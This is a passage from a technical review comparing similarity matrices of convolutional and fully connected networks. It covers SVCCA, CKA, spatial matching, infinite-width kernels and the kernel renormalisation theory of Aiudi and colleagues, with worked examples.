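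*SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) recommends treating positions as samples when comparing two versions of the same convolutional layer, because each position depends on the same patch of the input in both versions. For different layers, it recommends flattening, because the patches have no natural correspondence. The same reasoning favours flattening for a comparison with a fully connected layer, whose units depend on the whole input.

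CCA takes a lot of computation on flattened layers. For a layer with 16 channels at 32 by 32 positions, the covariance matrix has about 268 million entries. Raghu and colleagues reduce the computation by applying a Fourier transform to each channel, which rewrites its spatial pattern as a sum of waves without changing the CCA score. If the dataset contains every shifted copy of each image and the layers wrap around at the edges, the covariance between different waves is zero. That leaves 1,024 blocks of 16 by 16 entries, or about 262,000 entries in total. Real datasets don't contain every shifted copy, but Raghu and colleagues found that the covariance of one channel in an image network was still approximately diagonal after the transform.

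They used this shortcut to compare a plain convolutional network with a residual one on CIFAR-10. The lower layers were noticeably similar, and similarity decreased towards the output. Kornblith and colleagues found a similar pattern when they applied SVCCA to two convolutional designs of their own, but concluded that only CKA showed a meaningful correspondence between the layers. The main numerical result of Raghu and colleagues comes from a fully connected layer, so it doesn't depend on how positions are handled. The 25 most important directions that SVCCA found in this 512-unit layer gave nearly the same accuracy as the full layer.

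### Matching positions for each pair of images

Wald, Ulrich and colleagues (2024), in *Decoupling Semantic Similarity from Spatial Alignment for Neural Networks*, argue that an object's location should not affect how similar two images are. They therefore find the best matching of positions separately for every pair of images. They say the shape metric also finds the best shift for each pair, but Williams and colleagues' formula uses a single shift for all inputs. That shift aligns two networks and can't make A and B similar within one network.

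To test the matching, Wald and colleagues cut two 64-by-64-pixel crops from each image in a set and passed them through ResNet18, an 18-layer residual network. The two crops were offset vertically by 20 pixels, so they shared more than two-thirds of their content. Same-position similarity was low until the last layer, where it rose slightly. Matched similarity was high throughout the network.

Matching can only raise the similarity of two different inputs, and it leaves self-similarities unchanged. In ResNet18, same-position similarities were on average 30% lower than matched ones, and more than 40% lower in the layers with the most positions. The gap varied between pairs of inputs, so matching does more than rescale the matrix and can change scale-invariant scores such as CKA.

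Wald and colleagues then used the similarities to search 5,000 video frames for the one most like each of 2,000 others, excluding frames from the same video. They scored each result from 0 to 1 by how well the objects in the two frames agreed. With cosine similarity, matching raised the score from 0.750 to 0.846 for BiT-50, a convolutional network, and from 0.280 to 0.835 for CLIPSeg, a Transformer that outlines objects. The gains were smaller for larger collections, probably because these are more likely to contain a frame with the same objects in the same places.

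This is good evidence that matching finds similar content better than flattening when objects move. It doesn't show that matching is better than pooling, because Wald and colleagues did not test the pooled vectors that search systems commonly use.

Their evidence about what classifiers themselves use is weaker. They correlated the similarity of two images in the last hidden layer with the difference between the images' predicted class probabilities. A more negative correlation is better. Matching improved the correlation in 19 of 21 combinations of network and similarity function, but the correlations were still weak. For ResNet18 with cosine similarity, the correlation went from −0.276 to −0.326. For ConvNeXt V2, a more recent convolutional network, it got worse, from −0.134 to −0.098.

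Matching is also slow. For a layer with 64 by 64 positions, finding the best pairing took 1.52 seconds per pair of images on one processor core. At that rate, a matrix for 500 probe inputs would take about 53 hours. An approximation that reached 96.8% of the maximum similarity would reduce this to about six hours.

The best pairing can change from one pair of inputs to the next, so the matched matrix may not consist of the inner products of any single set of vectors. The guarantee that CKA is never negative therefore no longer applies.

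The choice of matrix also affects comparisons between networks. When Wald and colleagues computed a flattened and a matched matrix from the same activations, CKA between the two was below 1, especially in early layers. Replacing flattened matrices with matched ones changed CKA between different networks trained on CIFAR-100 by −0.175 to +0.025. Wald and colleagues don't recommend one type of matrix over the other for comparing networks, because there is no good benchmark for deciding between them.

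### Differences in practice

Researchers who use the same measure may handle positions differently. Wald and colleagues describe linear CKA as comparing activations at the same position, which is flattening. *SEIS* (2026) describes standard CCA and CKA as treating positions as samples. Its own method treats positions as features and channel-input pairs as samples, to test whether a layer preserves spatial information when an image is transformed.

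Some studies treat spatial positions differently depending on the similarity measure. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) flattens activations for linear CKA but treats positions as samples for PWCCA and Procrustes. When two convolutional layers have different spatial sizes, it pools each channel to a single number. If CKA and Procrustes disagree in such a study, the cause could be either the measures or the different treatment of positions.

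Pooled scores are also hard to interpret without an untrained network for comparison. *Data-Efficient ConvNeXt Pretraining for High-Resolution Sentinel-1 GRD SAR Representation Learning* (2026) used CKA on pooled features to compare networks trained on different amounts of satellite radar data. A randomly initialised network scored about 0.65 to 0.70 against the fully trained one. On one set of flood images, networks trained on 25% and 50% of the data scored only 0.733 and 0.726. The paper's explanation for the untrained network's high score is its convolutional structure. Pooling may also contribute, because the averaged outputs of random filters can still reflect an image's overall brightness and texture.

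### What should a comparison with a fully connected layer report?

The flattened matrix is the best starting point because it uses the same formula for both architectures, without adding tolerance for shifts to only one of them. It also suits the network of Aiudi and colleagues, whose output layer uses the whole flattened vector, with different weights at different positions. If a network averages over positions before its output layer, the output can depend only on the pooled vector, so the comparison should also include the pooled matrix and identify the averaging as part of the architecture.

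The pooled matrix is a useful second result even without such averaging, because the flattened matrix leaves out similarities between different positions, which have a role in the theory of Aiudi and colleagues. A report should therefore give the change matrix, ΔK, for both versions, treating positions the same way before and after training. It should also state the numbers of channels and positions, whether the activations come from before or after any pooling layer, and how the entries were normalised. If the architectures differ only in the pooled matrices, the report must include the untrained values, because A and B show that pooling can produce the largest possible difference before any training.

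## How do the two architectures' matrices differ before training?

Flattening avoids the differences that pooling adds, but a fully connected and a convolutional layer with random weights still usually give different similarity matrices for the same inputs when their units are nonlinear. In wide layers, we can calculate this difference in advance because each matrix hardly depends on the particular random weights.

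### Why the matrix of a wide random layer settles down

Each entry of the similarity matrix is an average over hidden units. In an untrained fully connected layer, every unit has its own weights, drawn independently from the same distribution. The products σ(h_i(μ))σ(h_i(ν)) are therefore N independent samples of one random quantity, and by the law of large numbers their average approaches its expected value as N grows:

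O(μ,ν) → K(μ,ν) = E[σ(h(μ)) σ(h(ν))]

The limit K is the infinite-width kernel. Lee, Bahri and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes*, show that the variance of each entry shrinks as 1/N, so a layer four times as wide has deviations half as large. They extend the argument to deep networks by taking each layer's width to infinity in turn. The kernel is also called the NNGP, for "neural network Gaussian process", after Radford Neal's 1994 result that the outputs of an infinitely wide random network on any finite set of inputs follow a joint Gaussian distribution, whose covariance comes from this kernel.

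A convolutional layer's similarity matrix converges to its infinite-width limit more slowly than that of a fully connected layer with the same number of units. Positions within a channel are not independent, so the size of the deviations depends mainly on the number of channels, which are. Novak, Xiao and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian Deep Convolutional Networks with Many Channels are Gaussian Processes*, observed this slower convergence when they estimated kernels from random networks. They also found that averaging over many narrow networks works about as well as one wide network, since the variance depends on the width multiplied by the number of networks.

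### The fully connected kernel

Suppose the weights are independent Gaussian numbers with mean zero and variance one, and the biases are zero. A unit's pre-activations on two inputs are then weighted sums of the same Gaussian numbers, so they have a joint Gaussian distribution. When we multiply the two sums and take the expected value, every term with two different weights vanishes, which leaves

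C(μ,ν) = E[h(μ) h(ν)] = (1/N₀) Σ_j x_j(μ) x_j(ν)

This is the inner product of the two whole inputs, divided by their length. Two variances and a covariance determine the joint distribution of a pair of Gaussian variables with mean zero, so K(μ,ν) depends only on C(μ,μ), C(ν,ν) and C(μ,ν). Scrambling the pixels of every image in the same way preserves all the inner products, so it doesn't change the fully connected kernel.

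For rectifiers the expected value has a closed form. If θ is the angle between the two inputs, then

K(μ,ν) = (1/2π) √(C(μ,μ) C(ν,ν)) [sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ]

This is one of the arc-cosine kernels that Cho and Saul introduced in 2009. *Analysis and Extension of Arc-Cosine Kernels for Large Margin Classification* (2011) interprets such a kernel as the inner product of two inputs after a large random network has transformed them. Dividing by the self-similarities, which are C(μ,μ)/2 and C(ν,ν)/2, gives the normalised similarity:

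k = (1/π) [sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ]

The similarity between two inputs' hidden representations falls from 1 when the inputs point in the same direction to 1/π when they are orthogonal and 0 when they are opposite. Orthogonal inputs still have representations with positive similarity because rectifiers never output negative values.

### The local kernel, and why only same-position terms survive

The derivation for a convolutional layer is the same, with patches in place of whole inputs. For patch i of one input and patch j of another, the covariance is

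C_ij(μ,ν) = (1/M) Σ_m x_(Si+m)(μ) x_(Sj+m)(ν)

The local kernel K_ij(μ,ν) is the expected product of the activations on these two patches. For rectifiers, it follows from the formula above, with θ as the angle between the patches.

Flattening averages the local kernel over matching positions:

K_flat(μ,ν) = (1/n) Σ_i K_ii(μ,ν)

The same average determines the predictions of an infinitely wide convolutional network whose output layer has separate weights for each position. The covariance between the network's outputs on two inputs is a sum over all pairs of positions, and each term includes a product of two output weights. For different positions these weights are independent, so the expected value of their product is zero and only the same-position terms remain. Aiudi and colleagues recover this result from their theory when channels far outnumber training examples. With fewer channels, the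 terms for different positions can contribute again through the renormalised kernel.

### Convolutional and locally connected networks share one kernel

Weight sharing has no effect on K_flat. Each same-position term involves the filter at only one position, and that filter has the same distribution whether or not other positions use it. Novak and colleagues proved that without pooling, convolutional and locally connected networks have identical infinite-width kernels at any depth. The equality carries over from layer to layer because each same-position term depends only on same-position terms in the layer below.

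Weight sharing therefore can't affect the predictions of an infinitely wide network without pooling. These two architectures also have the same expected flattened matrix before training, so any systematic difference between them afterward must come from training.

A pooling layer brings back the terms for different positions. Images with 32 by 32 positions then have 1,048,576 terms per pair of images instead of 1,024, which is why Novak and colleagues estimated pooled kernels by sampling. For locally connected networks, they treat the terms for different positions as zero, so pooling changes only the scale of the kernel. These terms are exactly zero for activation functions whose average output is zero, such as the hyperbolic tangent. With rectifiers they are positive, because the outputs are independent and have positive averages. If all patches have the same norm, however, these terms only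 add the same constant to every entry, and centring removes it.

Favero, Cagnetta and Wyart (2021), in *Locality defeats the curse of dimensionality in convolutional teacher-student scenarios*, found the same two averages for the neural tangent kernel, a related kernel that describes how gradient descent trains an infinitely wide network. They then asked how much each property helps the kernel learn a function built from small patches. They calculated that the error falls as a power of the number of training examples, with an exponent that depends on the filter size and not on the size of the whole input. The calculation relies partly on non-rigorous methods from physics, but their experiments support it. Weight sharing doesn't change the exponent, but without it the number of examples needed is multiplied by the number of positions. Mori and Weber found a similar factor for training steps.

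### An example with a shared patch

Suppose the units are rectifiers and the inputs are U = (1, 1, 1, 1) and V = (1, 1, −1, −1), each divided into two patches of length two. Their first patches are identical, their second patches are opposite, and all four patches have the same norm.

In the fully connected layer, the inner product of U and V is 1 + 1 − 1 − 1 = 0, so the angle between them is 90 degrees. The expected similarity is 1/(2π) ≈ 0.159 and both self-similarities are 0.5, so the normalised similarity is 1/π ≈ 0.32.

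In the convolutional layer, the angle between the first patches is zero, so they contribute 0.5. The second patches are opposites, so no rectifier is active on both and they contribute 0. The flattened similarity is therefore (0.5 + 0)/2 = 0.25. The self-similarities are again 0.5, so the normalised similarity is 0.5. Even before training, the convolutional layer makes the two inputs more alike than the fully connected layer does.

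The difference comes from whether the kernel averages over patches before or after applying the curve k. When all patches have the same norm, the cosine between two whole inputs is the average of the cosines between their patches. The fully connected kernel applies k to this average, whereas the convolutional kernel applies k to each patch cosine and then averages the results. For rectifiers, k curves upwards as a function of the cosine (its slope is 1 − θ/π, which rises from 0 to 1), so with equal patch norms the convolutional similarity is at least as high as the fully connected one for every pair of inputs. The two are equal only if all the patch cosines are the same.

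Other activation functions can eliminate the difference between the two architectures' similarities. The table gives normalised similarities for U and V, and for a second pair whose first patches are identical and whose second patches are orthogonal. The error function is an S-shaped curve much like the hyperbolic tangent.

| Activation function | Opposite second patches: fully connected | Opposite second patches: convolutional | Orthogonal second patches: fully connected | Orthogonal second patches: convolutional |
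|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rectifier | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Error function | 0 | 0 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Linear | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The theory of Aiudi and colleagues assumes an odd activation function, one for which σ(−h) = −σ(h). For any such function, the similarity of U and V is zero in both architectures because the contributions of the two patches cancel. The size of the initial difference therefore depends on the activation function as well as the architecture, and a result for rectifiers may not hold for networks with hyperbolic tangents.

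Pooling raises the convolutional similarity of U and V further, to 0.71, because the first patch of V also matches the second patch of U. The pooled value depends on how the patches within an input relate to each other. If the second patches were (1, −1) and (−1, 1) instead, the fully connected and flattened values would still be 0.32 and 0.50, but the pooled value would be 0.62.

In small networks, random variation can hide the difference. With 200 fully connected units, the unnormalised similarity of U and V has a standard deviation of about 0.034 around its expected value of 0.159. With 100 channels at two positions, which also makes 200 units, the standard deviation is about 0.056 around 0.25. If we drew one network of each kind, the fully connected one would have the higher similarity roughly one time in twelve. Averaging over many random starts or using wider networks solves this problem.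 *Invariance of Weight Distributions in Rectified MLPs* (2017) sampled a network with 1,000 hidden units to compare with the curve k. At that width, the standard deviation for a pair like U and V would be only about 0.015.

### What depth does

Each layer of a deep fully connected network applies the same kind of formula to the kernel of the layer below. For rectifiers without biases, the formula is k, and applying it repeatedly pushes all similarities towards 1. Suppose we add layers to both networks in the example, and the later convolutional filters cover both positions, wrapping around at the edges. The normalised similarities of U and V are then as follows.

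| Hidden layers | Fully connected | Convolutional, flattened | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.01 |

Depth removes most of the difference between the two architectures, along with most of the difference between inputs. Xiao, Pennington and Schoenholz (2019) analyse this for networks that are both very wide and very deep in *Disentangling Trainability and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*. In most cases the kernel approaches a limit, set by the variances of the weights and biases, in which every pair of different inputs has the same similarity. In the "ordered" phase all inputs become identical, while in the "chaotic" phase even similar inputs move apart until their similarity reaches a fixed value below 1. The kernel approaches its limit exponentially fast in both phases, and much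 more slowly on the critical line between them.

Convolution adds a second effect, because each convolutional layer averages the covariances of neighbouring positions. Xiao and colleagues split the remaining information in the kernel into spatial waves and show that every wave except the uniform one shrinks with each layer. Eventually all positions behave alike, each like a fully connected network, so the flattened kernel of a very deep convolutional network is almost the same as the fully connected kernel. Xiao and colleagues use this to explain an earlier observation that the accuracy of very deep convolutional networks declines towards that of fully connected ones.

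With pooling, the matrices of convolutional networks still differ from those of fully connected networks at any depth, because the pooled kernel includes the similarities between positions. The difference appears, for example, in the condition number of the neural tangent kernel, which is the ratio of its largest to its smallest eigenvalue. A high condition number makes some patterns in the data very slow to learn. On the critical line, for 20 inputs and 36 positions, the predicted condition number is 11 for fully connected and flattened convolutional networks and 361 for pooled ones.

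These limits describe extremely deep networks. In a network with a few layers, the patches still matter, and adding layers can at first improve a convolutional kernel. Novak and colleagues note that shallow convolutional kernels can miss nonlinear interactions between distant pixels, because a single layer only adds up comparisons of separate patches.

### How much does the untrained architecture matter in practice?

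Classifying images with the kernels gives the cleanest comparison, because the hidden features never change. The method predicts a test image's label from the training labels, using only the similarities between images. Novak and colleagues report an error on CIFAR-10 of 41.06% for the fully connected kernel, 32.86% for the convolutional kernel without pooling and 22.57% with pooling. On easier datasets, the convolutional kernel without pooling brought smaller gains, reducing error from 1.22% to 0.88% on handwritten digits and from 8.22% to 7.40% on pictures of clothing. The drop of 18 percentage points on CIFAR-10 between the fully connected kernel and the convolutional kernel with pooling is too large to dismiss, although these figures don't isolate the architecture perfectly because they use the best depth and settings for each kernel.

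Training can then lower a convolutional network's error below that of its kernel. Among networks that fitted the training images perfectly, the best convolutional network without pooling had an error of 24.76%, well below its kernel's, while the best fully connected network had an error of 45.52%, which was worse than its kernel's. The convolutional network improved on its kernel only with rectifiers and a large learning rate. With a small learning rate, its error was 33.31%, about the same as the kernel's.

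Neuroscientists have also tested untrained networks by comparing their dissimilarity matrices with those of the human visual system. Truzzi and Cusack (2020), in *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of Visual Activity in the Brain*, used RSA to compare versions of AlexNet, a convolutional network, with brain scans of 15 adults who viewed 92 images. They looked at the inferior temporal cortex (IT), a region involved in recognising objects. One variant of AlexNet matched IT better with random weights than the standard version did after training. Training worsened the match in most of the variant's convolutional layers, but improved it in every layer of the standard version except the first.

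Truzzi and Cusack conclude that architecture may matter more than learned weights for some networks. Their result is weaker evidence about convolution, because both versions were convolutional. The versions differed in how they normalised activations and in whether a fixed edge filter first removed colour from the image, and these differences were apparently enough to reverse the effect of training.

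Leutenegger (2026), in *Untrained CNNs Match Backpropagation at V1*, also found an advantage for random weights, but in early visual areas. Leutenegger compared a small convolutional network with brain scans of three people, using 720 images and five random starts. The table gives the rank correlations between the network's dissimilarity matrices and the brain's.

| Brain area | Untrained | Trained with backpropagation |
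|---|---|---|
| V1 (first visual area) | 0.076 | 0.034 |
| V2 (second visual area) | 0.043 | 0.019 |
| LOC (object-selective area) | −0.005 | 0.012 |
| IT | 0.008 | 0.013 (difference not significant) |

The correlations are tiny, although noise in the scans limited the possible correlation at V1 to about 0.07 to 0.11. Leutenegger attributes the V1 result to the convolutional architecture, but the study did not compare it with any other type of network. The study also pooled the convolutional activations, although the location of features is central to how V1 responds. In the untrained network, the first fully connected layer matched V1 better than any convolutional layer did.

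Random weights can do better still if researchers choose the architecture to suit the brain data. *Cognitive Neural Architecture Search Reveals Hierarchical Entailment* used an evolutionary search to find convolutional architectures that resemble the brain without any training. These networks scored higher than pretrained classifiers with both RSA and regression, which predicts brain responses from a weighted sum of the network's units. However, the search is a form of learning from brain data, so this is evidence of what a well-chosen architecture can do rather than what convolution provides by default.

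Other work gives training a larger role. In *Computational origins of shape perception*, untrained Transformers grouped objects by colour in their dissimilarity matrices, while all but the smallest trained ones grouped them by shape. Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues compared nine architectures with human IT on 62 object images in *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well*. The networks predicted IT well after they were trained on a visual task and their features were reweighted to fit the brain data. An architecture's matrix before training can therefore be a poor guide to its matrix after training.

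## What does theory predict that training changes?

Without pooling, weight sharing can affect a network's predictions only at finite width. Aiudi and colleagues calculate the effects of finite width in fully connected, locally connected and convolutional networks with one hidden layer. In their theory, training multiplies the fully connected kernel by a single number. It weights each patch separately in the locally connected kernel, and each pair of patches separately in the convolutional kernel. Their prediction of how the similarity matrix changes is less secure.

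### The model

The networks have one hidden layer of N units and a single output, with the factor 1/√N in front of the output sum. This is called standard scaling, and it leaves the hidden features close to their random start. For P training inputs with labels y(μ), the loss is

½ Σ_μ [y(μ) − f(x(μ))]² + (Tλ₀/2) Σ W² + (Tλ₁/2) Σ v²

The first term penalises errors and the other two penalise large weights. The theory models training as drawing a network at random with probability proportional to exp(−loss/T), where T is called the temperature, rather than following an optimiser step by step. In Bayesian terms, the weights start out as independent Gaussians, with variance 1/λ₀ in the hidden layer and 1/λ₁ in the output layer, and the labels then make some weights more probable than others. As T goes to zero, only networks that fit every label exactly remain. The formulas below use that limit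 and set λ₀ to 1, so the infinite-width kernel K is the same as before.

In the proportional limit, P and N grow together with the ratio α = P/N fixed. For the convolutional and locally connected networks, α = P/N_c, where the number of channels N_c grows and the number of positions n stays fixed. The infinite-width theory corresponds to α = 0, but practical networks are seldom that wide compared with their training sets.

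### From a whole network to one number

When the hidden weights are fixed, the output is a sum of fixed activations, each multiplied by a Gaussian output weight. The outputs on the training inputs are therefore jointly Gaussian with covariance O/λ₁, where O is the similarity matrix. O depends on the hidden weights, so the calculation has to average over them.

Take any list of P coefficients c(μ). The averages of exp(−cᵀOc/2λ₁) for all such lists determine the distribution of the outputs. Since O is a sum over units, and the units are independent before training, each average is the N-th power of an average for one unit:

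E[exp(−cᵀOc/2λ₁)] = (E[exp(−u²/2)])^N

u = (1/√(λ₁N)) Σ_μ c(μ) σ(h(μ))

The number u is the sum of one unit's activations on all the training inputs. The whole theory depends on treating u as Gaussian with mean zero and variance U = cᵀKc/(λ₁N). The average is then (1 + U)^(−1/2) for one unit and (1 + U)^(−N/2) for the network.

An infinitely wide network with kernel Q̄K would give the same answer if Q̄ were a random number with mean 1 and variance 2/N (a chi-squared variable with N degrees of freedom, divided by N). So before training, a finite network behaves like an infinite one whose kernel has a slightly uncertain overall scale. Baglioni, Keup and colleagues (2026) write the theory in this form and extend it to deeper networks in *Kernel Renormalization in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks*.

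In a wide network Q̄ starts out very close to 1, but each of the P labels is evidence about its value. When P is comparable to N, this evidence can move Q̄ a long way. In the proportional limit it settles at the minimum of

F(Q̄) = Q̄ − log Q̄ + (1/N) [log det R + yᵀR⁻¹y], where R = Q̄K/λ₁

R is the renormalised kernel. Putting it in place of the infinite-width kernel gives the predictions of the trained finite network. Setting the derivative of F to zero leaves a quadratic equation:

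Q̄² − (1 − α)Q̄ − αs = 0, where s = λ₁ yᵀK⁻¹y / P

The number s compares the labels with the outputs of untrained networks. If the labels look like the outputs of an untrained network, s is about 1 and Q̄ stays at 1 at any width. If s = 4, Q̄ is 2 when there are as many units as training inputs, and about 1.23 when there are ten times as many.

Q̄ is also the mean squared output weight after training, divided by its value before training, which was 1/λ₁. A Q̄ of 2 means that the output weights have grown by a factor of about 1.4.

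The renormalised kernel depends on Q̄ and λ₁ only through their ratio, so an infinitely wide network with a different λ₁ makes the same predictions as the finite one. Aiudi and colleagues conclude that a finite fully connected network of this kind can't outperform the best infinite one. At zero temperature, Q̄ cancels out of the average prediction for a new input and affects only how much predictions vary between trained networks.

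### How safe is the Gaussian approximation?

Aiudi and colleagues justify the approximation heuristically with the Breuer–Major theorem, a central limit theorem for sums of nonlinear functions of correlated Gaussian variables. The theorem suggests that u is close to Gaussian if the unit's activations on different inputs are only weakly correlated and no small group of inputs dominates the sum. The input dimension should therefore grow with P. In a convolutional network, the stride must also grow to keep the number of positions fixed.

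Linear units need no approximation, because u is then a sum of Gaussian numbers. *Feature learning in finite-width Bayesian deep linear networks* (Bassetti, Gherardi and colleagues, 2024) proves exact formulas for linear networks of any width, including convolutional ones. In the convolutional case a random matrix takes the place of Q̄, so the difference between the architectures isn't an artefact of the approximation.

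For nonlinear units, the support comes from simulation. *Predictive power of a Bayesian effective action* (Baglioni and Pacelli, 2024) found very good agreement between the theory and experiments on fully connected networks with one hidden layer. Baglioni, Keup and colleagues found the same for the training and test errors of a convolutional network with one hidden layer, trained on 500 images of handwritten digits. The original theory also assumes an odd activation function, but Baglioni and colleagues argue that a nonzero average activation, as in rectifiers, makes no difference in the proportional limit. Their theory for deep networks is less reliable, and in some cases it deviated from the simulations when P was 2.5 times the width.

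All of these tests concern outputs and errors. They are good evidence for the renormalised kernel in shallow networks, but they don't test the predicted change in the similarity matrix.

### One number, a vector or a matrix

With patches, each channel has a separate number u_i for every position i, and the three architectures differ in how these numbers are related. In a locally connected network the filters at different positions are independent, so the u_i are too. The calculation for one position then repeats n times and gives n separate factors Q̄(i). In a convolutional network all the u_i in a channel come from the same filter, so they are correlated. Their covariances are

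U(i,j) = cᵀK_ij c/(λ₁N)

where K_ij is the local kernel and N = N_c × n. The factor (1 + U)^(−N/2) becomes det(I + U)^(−N_c/2), where I is the identity matrix, and the single number Q̄ becomes an n by n matrix.

| Architecture | Infinite-width kernel | Renormalised kernel | Free quantities with four patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | K | Q̄ K | 1 |
| Locally connected | (1/n) Σ_i K_ii | (1/n) Σ_i Q̄(i) K_ii | 4 |
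| Convolutional | (1/n) Σ_i K_ii | (1/n) Σ_i Σ_j Q̄(i,j) K_ij | 10 |

Every kernel in the table also has a factor of 1/λ₁. The last count is 10 rather than 16 because Q̄ is symmetric. Aiudi and colleagues use the term "global kernel renormalisation" for the fully connected case and "local kernel renormalisation" for the convolutional case.

The output weights explain where the matrix comes from. Fix the output weights this time, and average over the filters. Two positions i and j of the same channel contribute v_i^a v_j^a K_ij to the covariance of the outputs, so the total weight on K_ij is

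Q̄(i,j) = (λ₁/N_c) Σ_a v_i^a v_j^a

Before training, this sum is close to zero for i ≠ j, as in the infinite-width kernel. Training can align the output weights at two positions. The similarity between different patches then starts to affect the predictions.

Such alignment does not affect the kernel of a locally connected network, whose terms for different positions are zero when the activation function is odd. It also has no effect in a fully connected network, which has only one patch. Comparisons between different patches therefore require both locality and weight sharing.

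Locality alone, however, gives the locally connected network some of the flexibility that distinguishes the convolutional network from the fully connected one. If the label depends only on the left half of an image, training can raise Q̄(i) for the patches on the left and lower it for the others, which no single factor can reproduce. Weight sharing adds the terms with i ≠ j.

These weights can also change the average prediction, because a matrix of weights doesn't cancel out of it the way a single number does. Finite convolutional networks could therefore outperform their infinite counterparts. The theory doesn't guarantee that they will, because weights that suit the training labels may not suit new inputs.

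### Which pairs of patches gain weight?

The equations for the convolutional Q̄ have no closed solution, but when channels far outnumber training inputs we can expand around the infinite-width value, the identity matrix. To first order in α,

Q̄(i,j) ≈ δ_ij + (α/(λ₁nP)) [ỹᵀK_ij ỹ − Tr(K_ij K̄⁻¹)]

where δ_ij is 1 if i = j and 0 otherwise, K̄ is the infinite-width kernel including its factor 1/λ₁, and ỹ = K̄⁻¹y. The 2023 preprint leaves out the factor 1/(λ₁n), although it follows from differentiating the preprint's own expression for F. The omission changes the size of the correction but not its sign or pattern.

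The first term in the brackets is large when the patches at i and j resemble each other in pairs of inputs whose adjusted labels ỹ have the same sign. The second term is the average value the first would have if the labels were the outputs of a random untrained network. A pair of positions therefore gains weight to the extent that its patch similarities match the labels better than they would by chance.

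The inputs A = (1,1,0,0) and B = (0,0,1,1) from the pooling example illustrate this, with linear units, two patches and λ₁ = 1. The only nonzero patch similarity between A and B is between the first patch of A and the second patch of B, and it equals 1. The renormalised kernel gives A and B a similarity of q/2, where q is the off-diagonal weight Q̄(1,2). This similarity is zero in expectation before training, and it is also zero after flattening. If all four entries of Q̄ were 1, the similarity between A and B would be 0.5, the same as each input's similarity with itself, and the whole kernel would be twice the pooled matrix. Training can thus move the effective kernel part of the way from flattening towards pooling.

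It can also go the other way. If the two inputs are the whole training set, the first-order formula gives

q ≈ α y(A) y(B)

With labels of 1 for both inputs and 50 channels, α is 0.04, so q is 0.04 and the effective similarity is 0.02. With labels of 1 and −1, the effective similarity is −0.02. The shift is small because there are 25 channels for each training input, but it is positive when the labels match and negative when they differ. A pooling layer, by contrast, makes A and B alike regardless of their labels.

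### Why the renormalised kernel isn't the similarity matrix

For the same two inputs, the renormalised kernel can change without any change in the similarity matrix. A has nothing in its second patch and B has nothing in its first, so at each position at least one of the two activations is zero. The flattened similarity of A and B is therefore exactly 0 throughout training. Their normalised pooled similarity stays at 1, because the filter is applied to the same nonzero patch (1,1) in both inputs. The effective similarity q/2 comes from the alignment of the output weights and does not appear in the hidden activations.

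Baglioni and colleagues stress that the renormalised kernel and the similarity matrix are conceptually distinct and coincide only at infinite width. In the fully connected theory, when Q̄ is 2, the renormalised kernel is twice the infinite-width kernel, yet each entry of the similarity matrix barely changes in a wide network. In one of their experiments with a different output scaling, the similarity matrix of a deep fully connected network developed clear blocks for the two classes, while the renormalised kernel that predicted the network's errors was a rescaled copy of the untrained kernel.

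The change matrix, ΔK, can still provide indirect evidence about the renormalised kernel, because the same theory predicts both and Q̄ appears in the formula for ΔK. If ΔK behaves as predicted, that supports the theory and therefore its claim about Q̄. A failed prediction would not show whether the error was in Q̄ or in the extra steps from Q̄ to ΔK. Because the theory gives a formula for Q̄ in terms of the output weights, a more direct check would be to measure how closely the output weights at different positions align after training.

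### The fully connected prediction

Aiudi and colleagues derive ΔK by adding a small extra term to the loss and differentiating with respect to it. A shorter route gives the same result. Fix the output weights, and treat each unit's list of activations on the P training inputs, φ_i, as a Gaussian vector with covariance K. Fitting the labels exactly means that

(1/√N) Σ_i v_i φ_i = y

The left-hand side has covariance Q̄K/λ₁, and its covariance with φ_i is v_i K/√N. The standard rule for conditioning one Gaussian vector on another then gives φ_i a new mean and a new covariance:

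mean: (v_i/√N)(λ₁/Q̄) y

covariance: K − (v_i²/N)(λ₁/Q̄) K

Each unit's activations shift slightly towards the labels, or away from them if its output weight is negative, and they become slightly less variable. To get the similarity matrix, we average φ_i φ_iᵀ over the units, using the fact that the mean of v_i² is Q̄/λ₁. Subtracting K leaves

ΔK = −(1/N) [K − (λ₁/Q̄) y yᵀ]

For example, let N = 1,000 and λ₁ = Q̄ = 1, and take two inputs with an initial similarity of 0.1. Their similarity rises by 0.0009 if both have the label 1, and falls by 0.0011 if their labels are 1 and −1. Training makes inputs with the same label more similar and inputs with opposite labels less similar, but each entry of the similarity matrix changes by only about 1/N. A shift of order 1/√N in every unit is enough to fit the labels because the output adds up N such shifts. The similarity matrix averages their squares,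 which are of order 1/N.

As the network gets wider, the change in each entry of the similarity matrix vanishes, but the change in the matrix as a whole does not. When the number of training inputs P equals the number of units N and the labels are 1 and −1, the entries of the label term are about 1/N in size, but its one nonzero eigenvalue is P/N = 1. For comparison, the average eigenvalue of K for hyperbolic tangents is below 1. A histogram of entries would therefore show almost no change in a wide network, while a measurement along the direction of the labels could show a large one. The eigenvalue does shrink with width if the probe inputs are a fixed subset of the training inputs, such as 500 of them, because the subset doesn't grow with the network.

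### The convolutional prediction, term by term

The same steps work for a convolutional layer, with a separate activation vector for each position of each channel. If K_ij stands for the P by P matrix of similarities between patch i and patch j, then

ΔK = −(1/(λ₁Nn)) Σ_i Σ_j Q̄(i,j) Σ_k K_ki [R⁻¹ − R⁻¹y yᵀR⁻¹] K_jk

Here R is the convolutional renormalised kernel. The preprint omits the factor 1/n from its formula and from its expression for the untrained matrix, although its definition of the similarity matrix includes an average over positions. Baglioni and colleagues divide the sum in the renormalised kernel once by the number of patches, which confirms the value q/2 for A and B.

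K_ki and K_jk relate patch k of the two probe inputs to patches i and j of all the training inputs. Q̄(i,j) is the weight that training has given to that pair of positions. The first term in the brackets is the decrease in random variation from having to fit the labels, and the second is the direct effect of the labels themselves. With a single patch, the formula reduces to the one for fully connected networks.

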